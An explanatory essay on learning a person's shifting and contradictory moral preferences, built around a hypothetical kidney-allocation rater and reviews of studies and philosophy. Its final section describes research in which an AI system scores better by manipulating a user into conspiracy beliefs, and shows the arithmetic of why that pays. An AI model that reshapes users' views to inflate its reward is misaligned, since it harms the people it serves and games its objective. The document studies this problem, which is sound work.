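Maya might have read something in March and thought differently from then on, rather than drifting gradually. A break test checks for this by comparing a model that uses the same weights throughout with one that uses different weights before and after a certain date. The test reports a break if the second model fits better by more than chance would explain.

In the example, the drop from 1.0 to 0.4 has a standard error of √(0.04 + 0.09), or 0.36. If her weight hadn't changed, a gap that large would still appear about one time in ten, so a test at the usual 5% level would not detect a break. But the test would also miss a real drop of 0.6 more than 60% of the time. If a second session also gave an estimate of 0.4, the standard error would fall to 0.29 and the test would barely detect the break.

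False alarms are more likely when the developer doesn't know which feature might have changed, or when. Testing all eight patient features at the 5% level gives about a one in three chance of at least one false alarm, if the tests are independent, and searching for the most likely date of a change raises that chance further. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real changes. A break test also handles gradual change poorly, because it will split a slow decline somewhere in the middle, and the weights on both sides of the split will be wrong for most of the period.

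People learning from feedback can also mistake noise for a real change. In a task described in *Methamphetamine-induced adaptation of learning rate dynamics depend on baseline performance*, real changes came every 30 to 35 trials, but some of the feedback was misleading. Someone who treats each piece of misleading feedback as a real change will have trouble learning how rare such changes are. A system that revises Maya's profile after every surprising answer has the same problem, because it will count each revision as a change in her values and judge another change more likely.

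### Systems tested on artificial changes

Maya might change her mind about children but still care just as much about life-years, and recency weighting would discard old evidence about both. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) describes a system meant to discard only outdated evidence. The system chooses which of several responses to show a user, predicts how they will rate it, and keeps a running average of its errors for that user. When an error exceeds that average, the system lowers its confidence only in the features behind that prediction. It then tries more options where it has become uncertain.

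They tested it on a dataset in which 1,500 people had rated responses from 21 language models. After training the system, they reversed every rating from half of the people, so that each person's favourite response became their least favourite. The responses chosen by the full system earned an average rating of 0.641 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.616 without selective forgetting, 0.560 with the best sliding window, and 0.542 with random choice. The sliding window was a weak baseline, and a version that periodically restarted its record of uncertainty came within about 0.02 of the full system. When the researchers reversed the ratings of three-quarters of the people, a model that never updated did worse than random choice.

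The experiment used real ratings but artificial changes. Each affected person reversed on everything, so it didn't test the partial change that the system was designed for. The running average also reacts very quickly, because the latest error makes up 70% of it. This helps when every change is complete and permanent. But if Maya picks patient A over patient B 62% of the time, she picks B 38% of the time without having changed, and each of those answers could trigger some forgetting.

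A system can also ask the user. In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent a written memory of each user's preferences and compared having it ask questions before acting with having users correct it afterwards. Language models played the users. In one task, the agent fetched and put away household objects for 40 simulated users. Halfway through, the researchers switched each user's preferences, for example from Coke to Sprite.

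The agent that could only ask beforehand succeeded 54.1% of the time before the switch and 35.7% after it, even after another round of training with the new preferences. An agent with no memory succeeded 44.8% of the time after the switch. The first agent stopped asking questions because its notes were already confident, so it kept serving Coke. After the switch, the success rate was 68.3% with corrections alone and 68.8% with both kinds of feedback. Asking beforehand worked better in a shopping task, where the first agent succeeded 56.0% of the time after the switch, but corrections still helped.

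This suggests asking Maya some questions whose answers the system already expects to predict correctly, because it would otherwise never discover that those answers had changed. But the corrections in the experiment were unusually easy to use. A simulated user who now prefers Sprite says so, and the agent rewrites its note. If Maya overrules the system on a close call between two patients, her priorities may have changed, or she may just have decided differently this time.

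### Repeats, response times and reasons

Repeating questions within a session, as Keswani and colleagues did, gives a direct measure of noise, because Maya's values have little time to change in between. Suppose she picks patient A with probability $p_1$ in one session and $p_2$ in another. If one choice doesn't influence the next, the disagreement between sessions exceeds the average disagreement within them by exactly:

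$$(p_1 - p_2)^2$$

If Maya goes from picking A 80% of the time to 50%, two answers from the same session disagree 32% of the time at first and 50% later, an average of 41%. Answers from different sessions disagree 50% of the time. Even this large change therefore raises disagreement by only nine percentage points, and a developer would need many repeated pairs to detect it. If Maya remembers her first answer and repeats it, she will seem more consistent within sessions than she is, which makes the change between sessions look larger.

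An excess doesn't prove that the change will last, since mood and tiredness also vary from day to day. Checking whether it lasts takes later sessions at different intervals, so the developer could repeat the session within a few days of a surprising result and again a month or two later. The effects of a bad night's sleep should be gone by the second session, and those of a news story may have faded by the third. If the surprising session is the last one on record, no method of analysis can show whether its result would have lasted.

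Ratings need an extra precaution because people's standards can shift too. If Maya gives a patient 70 out of 100 on Monday and a similar patient 60 on Thursday, she may simply be marking more strictly. In *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), people scored an AI agent's behaviour in real time. The method compared only scores from the same five-second window, assuming that standards hold steady for that long, and ignored differences smaller than 5% of the range of scores. The developer could likewise compare Maya's ratings only within a session, then check whether the trade-offs they imply have changed between sessions.

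Response times can add information without more questions. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) argues that a model which learns from examples in its prompt can't always work out a new person's weights from choices alone, but can if it also has response times. It uses the drift-diffusion model, in which evidence for the two options builds up unsteadily until it reaches a threshold. ("Drift" here means the pull towards the better option, not a change over the months.) *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) notes that this model is consistent with Bradley–Terry choices, so it adds a prediction about time without changing those about choice. Close calls should take longer: leaving out reading time, Maya should need about 29% longer on average for a pair where she picks A 62% of the time than for one where she picks A 88% of the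 time.

If she used to answer a pair of patients slowly and inconsistently, and now answers it quickly and always the same way, the change is probably not due to chance. But she might be answering quickly because she is bored. The simplest version of the model also predicts that she takes equally long over a pair whichever patient she picks, whereas people in the first kidney experiments took longer over their unusual answers.

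The developer can also ask Maya why she changed. Keswani and colleagues concluded that choices alone are a poor guide to how and why people's moral preferences change, and each of the four patterns they found could have several causes. Maya's explanation is evidence, but the choice blindness experiments show that people can sincerely explain answers they never gave. The developer can best use her reason by predicting her other answers from it. If she really thinks a parent's life counts for no more than anyone else's, her weight on children should have fallen in every kind of pair, including new pairs that an extra child would previously have decided. If it has fallen only in the pair she was asked to explain, she probably came up with the reason afterwards.

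### HugAgent

Language models can read Maya's reasons as well as her choices, which might help them anticipate when her views will change. Li, Mo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *HugAgent* with 54 people, who remained from more than 120 after quality checks. The topics were healthcare, surveillance cameras and zoning (the rules on what may be built where). Each person filled in a questionnaire about their views and their reasons for them, and a chatbot asked them 8 to 20 questions on each topic.

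The test has 1,742 items. In 356 of them, a model has to say what the person currently believes, for example whether more reliable technology would raise or lower their support for cameras. In the other 1,386, it has to predict the person's rating, or how much importance they would give a reason, under a new condition, such as camera footage being kept for only two days and checked only after problems. To measure how consistent people's own answers were, the researchers retested some of them after two weeks and used the results from 13.

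| | Current beliefs | Views under a new condition |
|---|---|---|
| People's own consistency after two weeks | 84.8% | 85.7% |
| Best model | 77.6% | 68.6% |
| Always guessing the most common answer | 65.8% | 58.2% |

A different model scored highest in each column. The scoring for new conditions is lenient, because a prediction counts as correct if it falls within one point on a five-point scale or two points on a ten-point scale. A guess of 5 out of 10 is therefore correct for any answer from 3 to 7. Even so, the best model scored only about ten percentage points higher than always giving the most common answer. The newest models tested, such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from late 2025, so current ones may do better.

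Most mistakes about direction came from failing to predict whether a view would move. On healthcare, GPT-4o got this right 49% of the time, but when it detected a move, it got the direction right 89% of the time. When people answered twice, their two answers agreed 80% of the time on whether their view would move, though with so few people the true figure could be anywhere from about 62% to 98%. The models tended to predict no change. That tendency might do little harm with ordinary survey answers, where most changes don't last, but it is a serious weakness in a system meant to detect when Maya's view has moved.

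More interview text barely helped. Using the full interview instead of five questions and answers raised accuracy on current beliefs by 5.2 points, a gain that could be due to chance, and changed accuracy on new conditions by less than one point. In a further test on surveillance, removing the first seven questions and answers hurt performance much more than replacing all the later ones with unrelated exchanges about the weather. The early answers apparently contained most of the useful reasons.

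The interviews did contain information about the individual. GPT-4o's accuracy on new conditions was 63.1% with the person's own interview on the topic and 39.3% with someone else's, which was about the same as with demographic facts alone. But with the person's own interview on a different topic, accuracy was only 44.6%. If the models had picked up values that apply across situations, what someone said about cameras should have helped more to predict their views on zoning. The researchers conclude that the models were matching related statements within a topic rather than learning how the person reasons.

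None of these shifts was a change over time. Someone who would support cameras if the footage were deleted after two days may care about privacy as much as before, and the condition just removes part of their objection. How well a model predicts such answers therefore doesn't show whether it can track how much the person cares about privacy from session to session. To test that, researchers would have to interview the same people again over months or years and repeat enough questions to know which views had actually changed.

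## What to do with contradictory answers

Some of Maya's answers conflict in ways that the passing of time doesn't explain. Within one session, she may see the same pair of patients twice and pick a different one each time, or prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. She also says that drinking shouldn't count, but keeps picking the lighter drinker. A system acting for her can't follow all of these answers, so its developer has to decide which to trust, or find out that she hasn't made up her mind.

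### Conflicts that need different treatment

If Maya picks patient A one time she sees pair 17 and patient B the next, a choice model can fit both answers by giving each patient a near-even probability of being chosen, as it would for any close choice. The answers contradict each other only if the developer takes each one to show what she always prefers.

A contradiction between a principle and a verdict is harder to handle. A Bradley–Terry model takes only choices between patients as input, so it reflects Maya's choices and leaves out her statement that drinking ought not to count. A language model with her whole record in its prompt has both, and may follow either one depending on the wording of the next question.

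Other answers only look contradictory because the record leaves out something that mattered. Suppose Maya gives a kidney to a patient who has waited seven years over one who has waited three, and later makes the opposite choice between two patients with the same recorded features. The later screen included a note that the seven-year patient had turned down an earlier kidney. Once the developer stores the note, the conflict disappears. But no two questions are alike in every respect, so a developer who keeps adding context can explain away any contradiction. The developer has better reason to keep the detail if it predicts new answers, such as Maya giving lower priority to other patients who refused a kidney, and if she agrees that it matters.

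People can also have a reason for breaking a seemingly obvious rule. In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) describe two gambles. Both offer a 20% chance of €30, but the first has a 42% chance of €9 and the second only 38%. Otherwise they pay nothing. The first looks plainly better, but one random draw settles both gambles, and one time in five the first pays nothing when the second would have paid €30. Someone who would bitterly regret that might sensibly take the second. In a 1992 experiment with the same odds and smaller prizes, 42% of 90 people chose the second.

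### A cycle of three choices

Suppose Maya compares three patients who match on everything except life-years and children.

| Patient | Life-years gained | Dependent children |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 |
| B | 13 | 1 |
| C | 16 | 0 |

She doubts that doctors can predict life-years very precisely, so she ignores any gap of less than five years and decides based on children instead. She therefore picks A over B and B over C. But C would gain six more years than A, so she picks C over A.

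A Bradley–Terry model gives each patient a score $s$. The probability of her three choices is:

$$L = \sigma(s_A - s_B)\;\sigma(s_B - s_C)\;\sigma(s_C - s_A), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The three gaps always add up to zero, so the model can make one choice more probable only by making another less probable. Starting from equal scores, any such change makes the overall fit worse. The best fit therefore gives all three patients the same score and every choice a probability of one half, which represents Maya as indifferent even though her three answers were firm.

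More data doesn't help. If Maya gave each answer ten times without exception, the scores would still be equal, and the model would assign her thirty answers a probability of about one in a billion. The weights are also misleading. Equal scores require one child to count for exactly as much as three life-years (or neither to count at all), so the fit implies an exchange rate that Maya has never used.

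A single cycle is weak evidence of a rule like hers, though. Someone who tosses a coin for each pair will produce a cycle one time in four. Someone with fixed weights who picks A over B 62% of the time, B over C 62% and A over C 73% will produce one about one time in five. The developer should repeat all three pairs before concluding anything. If the cycle recurs, the developer should use a model that allows thresholds and show Maya the three choices together. She may still think she has good reason to ignore small gaps. But if all three patients need the same kidney, she would pass over each of them for one of the others, so her rule needs a way to choose among the three before a system can use it.

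### Armstrong and Mindermann's sceptical argument

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a system couldn't work out which of a person's answers were mistakes, however much it observed. This result underlies Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' point that a woman who wants parents to lose could have produced Maya's record.

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function $R$ represents what the person values by giving each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner $p$ represents how the person gets from values to behaviour, including all their biases and mistakes. It turns a reward function into a policy, which specifies an action for every situation. A planner and a reward function fit the person if $p(R) = \pi$, where $\pi$ is the policy the person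 actually follows.

They then suppose that the system already knows the whole policy. It can predict everything Maya will do, so watching her longer would teach it nothing. Even so, every possible reward function fits her, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and simply outputs her policy. Three of the accounts that fit are very simple. If she picks A in pair 17, they look like this:

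| What she values | How she chooses | Her choice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (0 for A, 0 for B) | By a fixed habit of picking A | A |
| What she does (1 for A, 0 for B) | Always takes the higher reward | A |
| The opposite (−1 for A, 0 for B) | Always takes the lower reward | A |

The perfectly rational Maya and the perfectly anti-rational one make the same choice here, and they would do so in every other pair. The same trick works on more realistic accounts. For any planner $p$, define $-p$ as the planner that treats each reward function the way $p$ treats its negative. Then:

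$$(-p)(-R) = p(-(-R)) = p(R) = \pi$$

So if Maya in fact cares about patients and sometimes slips, another account fits equally well, in which she wishes them harm but usually acts against her own wishes, and gets what she wants only in the cases that are really slips. Acting on the wrong account could be disastrous. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever a system does for her, its loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible loss.

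Scientists usually prefer the simplest of rival explanations, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any account that fits Maya contains enough information to generate her policy, so none can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy alone. The three accounts in the table add only a few lines to that description, so they are close to the minimum. Reversing two signs also takes very little code, so the mirror image of the true account is about as simple as the true one.

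Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible account of Maya has to be longer, because it must also state how strong each of her biases is and when it operates, but they don't prove this step. Their proofs about simplicity depend on the programming language, since someone could invent one in which the sensible account is one character long. The proofs therefore assume a language in which basic operations, such as reversing a sign, are short.

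Asking Maya which answer was the mistake doesn't by itself refute the argument, because her reply is also behaviour and so part of her policy. If she says "I shouldn't have counted the drinking," she may value equal treatment and have made a mistake earlier, or she may value sobriety and be saying what sounds fair.

Yet people judge each other's values and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Sotala describes a task in which children get the treats on the tray they *don't* point at. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five treats and get the tray with two, although they understand the rule. Their behaviour is consistent with wanting fewer treats, but hardly anyone would interpret it that way. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this is because people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour, and that these assumptions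 don't come from observation alone. They call them normative assumptions, and hope that a small number will be enough for a system to infer the rest from data. If they are right, a developer can still learn Maya's values, but only by assuming something about her that her behaviour can't confirm.

### Assumptions about error

The simplest assumption is that mistakes are random, so whatever Maya chooses more often is what she prefers. The Bradley–Terry model makes this assumption. It handles misread numbers and lapses of attention well, but it handles a mistake she makes repeatedly badly. If she decides nearly every close pair by looking at drinking, a shortcut she would disown, another thousand choices will only give a more precise estimate of a value she doesn't hold.

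A developer who knows what form a mistake takes can include it in the model. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) inferred both people's biases and their preferences from the same choices. One of the biases was hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward loses value quickly at the start of a delay and more slowly later. In a common formula, a reward of $V$ after $D$ weeks feels like $V/(1+kD)$, where $k$ is how strongly the person discounts delayed rewards.

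Suppose $k$ is 1 and Maya's neighbour needs a lift to dialysis on a Saturday in ten weeks' time. A lie-in that morning is worth 10 to her. Helping is worth 15, but she won't feel the benefit until a week later. When she makes the promise, the lie-in feels like 10/11, or about 0.9, and helping feels like 15/12, or 1.25, so she agrees. On the morning itself, the lie-in feels like 10 and helping like 7.5, so she stays in bed. A model with discounting can explain both choices with the same two values, whereas a model that treats her mistakes as random would estimate that she values sleep and helping about equally.

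But it can't show that the promise reflects her values better than the morning does. The developer assumes this by calling the discounting a bias. Correcting for screen position requires the same kind of assumption, but a less controversial one. If Maya picks a patient 80% of the time when that patient is on the left of the screen and 50% of the time when the patient is on the right, the log-odds are 1.39 and 0. Averaging them removes the effect of position and leaves 0.69, or a 67% preference. Nobody objects, because nobody thinks the side of the screen matters morally. The developer could remove the effect of drinking with the same arithmetic, but that would assume drinking doesn't matter to Maya, which is the point in dispute.

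Modelling biases also takes a lot of detailed knowledge. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss anchoring, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of someone's social security number, changes how much they will pay for goods. To correct for anchoring, the developer would need to know how strongly it affects this person and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. However, *Human irrationality: both bad and good for reward inference* (2021) suggests that errors of a known form can be useful. If Maya never wavered, her choices between two patients would show which one she favours but not by how much. Her inconsistency on close calls shows how strong her preference is.

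Another option is to learn the biases from data instead of listing them in advance, an approach examined in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019). Armstrong and Mindermann describe an early version of this work, which starts from a planner that is close to rational apart from random noise and adjusts it to fit the person's behaviour. It also learns from examples that supply the correct interpretation of that behaviour. For Maya, those could be tasks where everyone knows what she is trying to do, like Jenke and King's election experiment, which told people which candidate was probably better. The developer then has to assume that she makes the same sorts of mistakes when choosing between patients as she does in those tasks.

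A more cautious system could keep several accounts of Maya, each with a probability. Say it starts out undecided between an account in which she values sobriety and one in which she only uses drinking to break ties. It then looks at ten pairs where everything else clearly favours the heavier drinker. On the first account she should pick the lighter drinker in 30% of such pairs, and on the second in 10%. If she does so three times out of ten, the evidence favours the sobriety account by:

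$$\left(\frac{0.3}{0.1}\right)^3 \times \left(\frac{0.7}{0.9}\right)^7 \approx 4.6$$

That account's probability rises from 50% to 82%. When the surviving accounts agree about a new case, the system can act, and when they disagree, it can ask Maya. This protects her from a system that is confidently wrong, but it means the system asks more questions and makes fewer decisions. The method also can't distinguish between accounts that predict the same behaviour. For example, one account might be that Maya values sobriety, and another that she has a prejudice against drinkers that she would reject on reflection. If both predict the same choices, their probabilities will stay where the developer first set them.

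The developer could also give special authority to Maya's views about her own preferences. Stuart Armstrong's 2019 research agenda for combining one person's preferences into a single utility function relies heavily on such views. It starts from the limited comparisons people make when they imagine a situation, then uses their views about their own preferences to help combine those preferences and resolve conflicts. Under this approach, Maya's wish not to be influenced by drinking would count against her choices, because it is a view about how she should choose. Reflective equilibrium would instead let her give up either the wish or the choices.

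These views can change as easily as the choices they are supposed to correct. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people for the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles. People disagreed, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of the answers. Maya's views about her preferences may also conflict, for example if she wants both to be consistent and to trust her first reaction. Someone would then have to decide which view to follow.

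### Do people correct their contradictions?

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, the economists Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tested what people do when they see their own inconsistencies. The 110 participants, mainly students, first read abstract rules and said whether they wanted each one to make choices for them. Six were standard principles of rational choice, for instance that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. Another six were their opposites, such as a rule that the same person should prefer C to A. Participants then chose between gambles with prizes of up to $30, picked to tempt them into breaking the standard rules. Finally, they saw each conflict between a rule they had selected and choices they had made, and could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was. Any of these decisions might determine what they were paid.

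About 85% of participants selected each standard rule as one they wanted to follow, compared with around 10% for the opposites. Those who had selected a rule broke it at least as often as those who hadn't. When participants saw the conflicts, they responded as follows.

| Rule they had selected | Conflicts | Changed choices | Dropped rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the same way when a question repeats | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
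| Avoid cycles | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Don't change choice when a rejected option disappears | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Take the gamble with better chances at every prize level | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six standard rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| All six opposite rules | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

In the remaining cases, people changed both, or changed their choices in a way that still broke the rule. When people changed a choice, Nielsen and Rehbeck regard the original as a mistake, because people had more information when they revised it. The high figure for repeated questions is encouraging for a developer who wants to ask Maya about pair 17, but it doesn't show which of two answers people regard as the mistake, because changing either one removes the conflict.

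Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed these data and ran a new experiment with 451 people on the rule about rejected options. They confirmed that people want to follow the standard rules, but found evidence that people see violations as mistakes only for that rule and the rule against cycles. They found no such evidence for the other four rules, including the one about repeated questions. For repeated questions, this may be because Nielsen and Rehbeck observed only seven conflicts with the opposite rule, too few for a useful comparison. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may not recognise violations of more complicated rules even when someone points them out.

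Herweg and colleagues thought the original experiment had made the standard rules look too attractive by placing them beside absurd ones and showing no reason to break them. In their version, 237 people saw only standard rules, described as "choice assistants", and a wish to avoid regret in the gambles could justify breaking a rule. Participants reviewed all their relevant choices, whether or not any conflicted. Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up endorsing the rule and following it, and as intentional if they ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it. About 70% of the violations that fitted either definition were intentional.

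Nielsen and Rehbeck offered revisions only to people who had already endorsed the rule. Their design tends to undercount intentional violators because it leaves out the people most likely to break the rule on purpose. Herweg and colleagues' design tends to overcount them. Participants had to click a button before they could change anything, so someone who hadn't endorsed a rule, had broken it and couldn't be bothered to revise would count as an intentional violator. Tiredness is a realistic worry because, in a version of Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment with more conflicts to review, people left 33% of their first conflicts unresolved and 65% of their last.

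The experiments suggest that people often want to remove a cycle once they see it, but a developer shouldn't assume every broken rule is an error. The experiments all used gambles for small sums. Maya may be less willing to revise a judgement about who should get a kidney, or more willing if inconsistency seems unfair to the patients.

### A dialogue that learns a personal definition

*Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024) describes a system that uses conversation to help people work out what they mean by a value. In the first study, 21 people watched a simulated farmer move around a grid of four orchards, each with a different owner, and said whether he behaved respectfully. Each person saw a few varied examples and briefly explained their judgements. GPT-4 Turbo then generated a guess about what those judgements depended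 on, such as whether the farmer stayed in his own orchard, along with other things to consider, such as whether he stole apples. People could accept or reject the guess and reconsider the examples. They also answered questions about cases where the system's prediction was least certain. Finally, the system put everything the person had said into a prompt, which a language model used to judge new behaviour on that person's behalf.

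Together, the participants relied on twelve different features, and only two of them used the same set. Some also combined features conditionally, for example by treating a trespass as respectful if the other farmer had trespassed first. Those judgements would look contradictory to anyone who recorded only the trespassing.

Each person then labelled 50 new examples, and the researchers tested the system on 20 of them. The system's balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to respectful and disrespectful cases, was 68%, compared with 50% for guessing. A language model that was given only people's initial explanations scored 59%, as did small neural networks each trained on 30 of one person's labels. A network trained on everyone's labels together scored 48%.

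A second study asked nine people what a self-driving car should do when it can't avoid killing someone. The system's accuracy was 65%, compared with 53% for the model that saw only the initial explanations. This time the personal neural networks did much better, at 79%, and the pooled one reached 77%. For moral dilemmas with a short list of clear features, training on 30 labelled answers gave higher accuracy than a conversation of about 18 minutes.

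The gain from the dialogue is also hard to interpret. The system had more of each person's words than the model it was compared with, so reflection may not explain the whole gain. People also supplied the test labels after the conversation, and several said that the system's suggestions had changed what they meant by respect. If the system suggests that stealing apples matters, and the person agrees and labels examples accordingly, it will predict those labels well partly because it influenced them. Blair and colleagues point out that the dialogue also helped in the driving study, where only one person reconsidered the examples. This suggests that it can help people communicate views they already hold. To separate the two effects, researchers could also collect labels before the conversation and compare the changes in labels with those of people who had no conversation.

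Newer assistants aren't necessarily more careful with conflicting answers. If Maya corrected Liang and colleagues' agent on a question she found hard to decide, it would rewrite its note about her and lose the evidence that she had been undecided.

### When the prompt creates the consistency

Nielsen and Rehbeck's absurd rules, which were the opposites of standard ones, help estimate how often people change their choices to fit whatever rule they see. Some participants had selected both a standard rule and its opposite. When their choices broke the standard rule, they changed them to fit it 40% of the time, compared with 19% for the opposite rule. Since the same people gave both sets of answers, perhaps half of their revisions towards the standard rules reflect a general readiness to comply rather than a view about how to choose.

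The difference disappeared with a harder rule. In an online experiment, Nielsen and Rehbeck asked 500 people about the standard rule that someone who prefers one gamble to another should still prefer it after both are mixed, in the same proportion, with a third gamble. People who broke this rule changed their choices to fit it 31% of the time, and people who broke the opposite rule changed their choices to fit that one equally often. Participants with below-average scores on a test of reflective thinking were about twice as likely to change their choices as to drop the standard rule, while those with above-average scores did each about equally often. A developer who saw only the revisions towards the standard rule could easily think people endorsed it when they were confused.

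People may also adopt a rule because they had no firm view to begin with. One participant wrote that the choices that broke the rule had been the hardest, and that they had switched them all to follow it. If Maya does the same on a close pair, her new answer is her own, but she formed it in response to the prompt, and a different prompt might have led her to a different answer. The choice blindness experiments suggest that she could then defend the new answer as if she had always held it.

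The developer can check for this by describing the conflict differently to two halves of a group. One half could read, "You said drinking shouldn't count. Do you want to change these choices?" The other half could read, "You chose the lighter drinkers. Do you still think drinking shouldn't count?" Both halves would have the same options, including leaving the conflict unresolved. If 70% of the first half changed their choices and 40% of the second half did, the outcome would have depended on the wording for at least 30% of people.

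When Maya is the only participant, the developer can word the conflict one way now and the other way a few months later, then test her on new pairs without mentioning the principle. If drinking no longer affects those choices, the system has good reason to follow the principle. If she resolves the conflict differently each time, the system should keep both answers and the wording that produced them, and ask her before making a decision that depends on drinking.

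## Which of a person's changing values a model should follow

Suppose further sessions confirm that Maya has for months given children almost no weight in any kind of pair. The developer would then have two accurate descriptions of her values, one from last year and one from now. The newer one is the obvious choice for predicting her next answer, but if the system makes decisions in her name, the developer needs a reason for it to follow either one.

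The main reason to follow a person's latest values is that she holds them now. She will have to live with the decision, and she can explain why she gave up the old view. Keswani and colleagues add that users will trust a system less if it misses changes they consider legitimate. But the latest values may result from illness, pressure or the system's own influence, and people sometimes ask others to hold them to what they believe now.

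### Binding a later self

Derek Parfit describes a case of this kind in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman will inherit a large estate in several years. He is a socialist and plans to give the land to the peasants, but knows his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think of him as no longer existing. If he asks her in middle age to revoke the document, she may feel that the only man who could release her from the promise no longer exists.

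The nobleman foresaw the change, said why he feared it and chose someone to resist it. Maya did none of those things, so his case gives her developer little reason to go back to last year's weights. Readers may also side with the young man because they share his politics. If a young landowner had made his wife promise to stop him if he later grew soft-hearted and tried to give his land away, fewer people would want her to keep her promise.

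Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give an everyday example. Alice has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. If she has a craving that will pass by morning, the rule was meant for this situation. If she has thought it over and would rather enjoy her meals, the assistant should not enforce the rule. A waiting period that let Alice cancel the rule by asking again the next day would help distinguish the two cases.

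### Advance directives in dementia

Alice can reconsider, but some people lose that ability. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discusses Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed remarkably happy. He imagines that before her illness she signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia, and that she now has pneumonia.

Dworkin thinks Margo's doctors should follow the directive. He distinguishes experiential interests, such as enjoying food or music, from critical interests, which concern what makes a life good as a whole. Margo still enjoys some experiences, but he believes she can no longer judge her life as a whole, so her earlier judgement still applies.

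Rebecca Dresser replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that many people don't plan their lives around an overall story, and that those who sign directives often know little about what dementia is like. Margo can't revise her directive in light of what she has since learned. Dresser would give priority to Margo as she is now, enjoying her days. She also suggests that Margo's psychology may have changed so much that the person who signed the directive has no clear authority over her.

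A system trained on Margo's old answers would probably refuse the antibiotics, and it could represent her former values perfectly in doing so. Dworkin and Dresser disagree about whether it should speak for her, and more of her old answers wouldn't settle that. Maya's case is easier because she can still judge her earlier view and has rejected it. Even Dworkin's argument therefore supports following her new one.

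### Values a person can't foresee

A person may also have to choose before a change happens. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses experiences that teach people something they couldn't have learned any other way and change what they care about. Her best-known example is having a first child. Maya can't judge motherhood by imagining it, because she doesn't know what it will be like for her or what she will want afterwards. Paul doubts that Maya could learn this from other parents' reports, since they don't show how she herself would respond. Paul suggests that people can instead choose based on whether they want to discover who they would become.

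Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) proposes that a person calculate an answer by weighing the values of their past, present and future selves. Suppose Maya is deciding whether to have a child. The scores below are out of ten, and each future Maya scores the life she would be living.

| | Weight | Has a child | Stays childless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past Maya | 0.2 | 2 | 8 |
| Present Maya | 0.5 | 5 | 6 |
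| Future Maya | 0.3 | 9 | 7 |

Having a child scores 0.2 × 2 + 0.5 × 5 + 0.3 × 9 = 5.6, and staying childless scores 6.7. With weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, having a child would score 7.1 and staying childless 6.8. The decision therefore depends on the weights, which Maya's answers don't determine. Adding the scores also assumes that a mother's 9 means the same as a childless woman's 9, though Maya will never be able to compare the two. And if Paul is right, Maya can't know the future scores when she has to choose.

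The method does make the developer's choice explicit. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) point out in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* that an assistant learning only from a person's history gives all the weight to past selves and none to future ones.

The developer could avoid assigning weights by following whichever values the person still holds after reflection, but the outcome can depend on the values the person starts with. The young nobleman and the middle-aged one might each think carefully and reaffirm his own view, just as Maya could reach two stable positions by learning the same facts in different orders. Reflection helps most when one view depends on a mistake.

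### When the system causes the change

So far, the system has only had to respond to changes in Maya's values. If it can also influence those values, it can score well by making her easier to satisfy.

Carroll and colleagues study this by extending the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of an AI system that acts over several steps. The standard model has a set of situations, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the situation, and one fixed reward function that scores each step. They add $\theta$, the person's "cognitive state", which covers anything that affects how they evaluate an outcome, including beliefs and moods as well as values. Each state has its own reward function $R_\theta$, and the system's action $a$ can change both the situation $s$ and the person:

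$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$$

This is the probability of the next situation and cognitive state, given the current ones and the action. The designer has to decide which version of the person scores each step.

In the paper's main example, an AI system can either show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which leaves him as he was or, if he has already become one, turns him back. Bob scores each action as follows:

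| Bob's outlook | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system adds up the scores Bob gives each step at the time. Doing nothing scores 10 per step, or 50 over five steps. Showing him conspiracy theories at every step scores −100 at first, then 100 at each of the other four steps once he has been converted, for a total of 300. Converting him gives a higher total than doing nothing from three steps onwards (100 against 30 at three steps), though the original Bob would give the five steps a total of −500.

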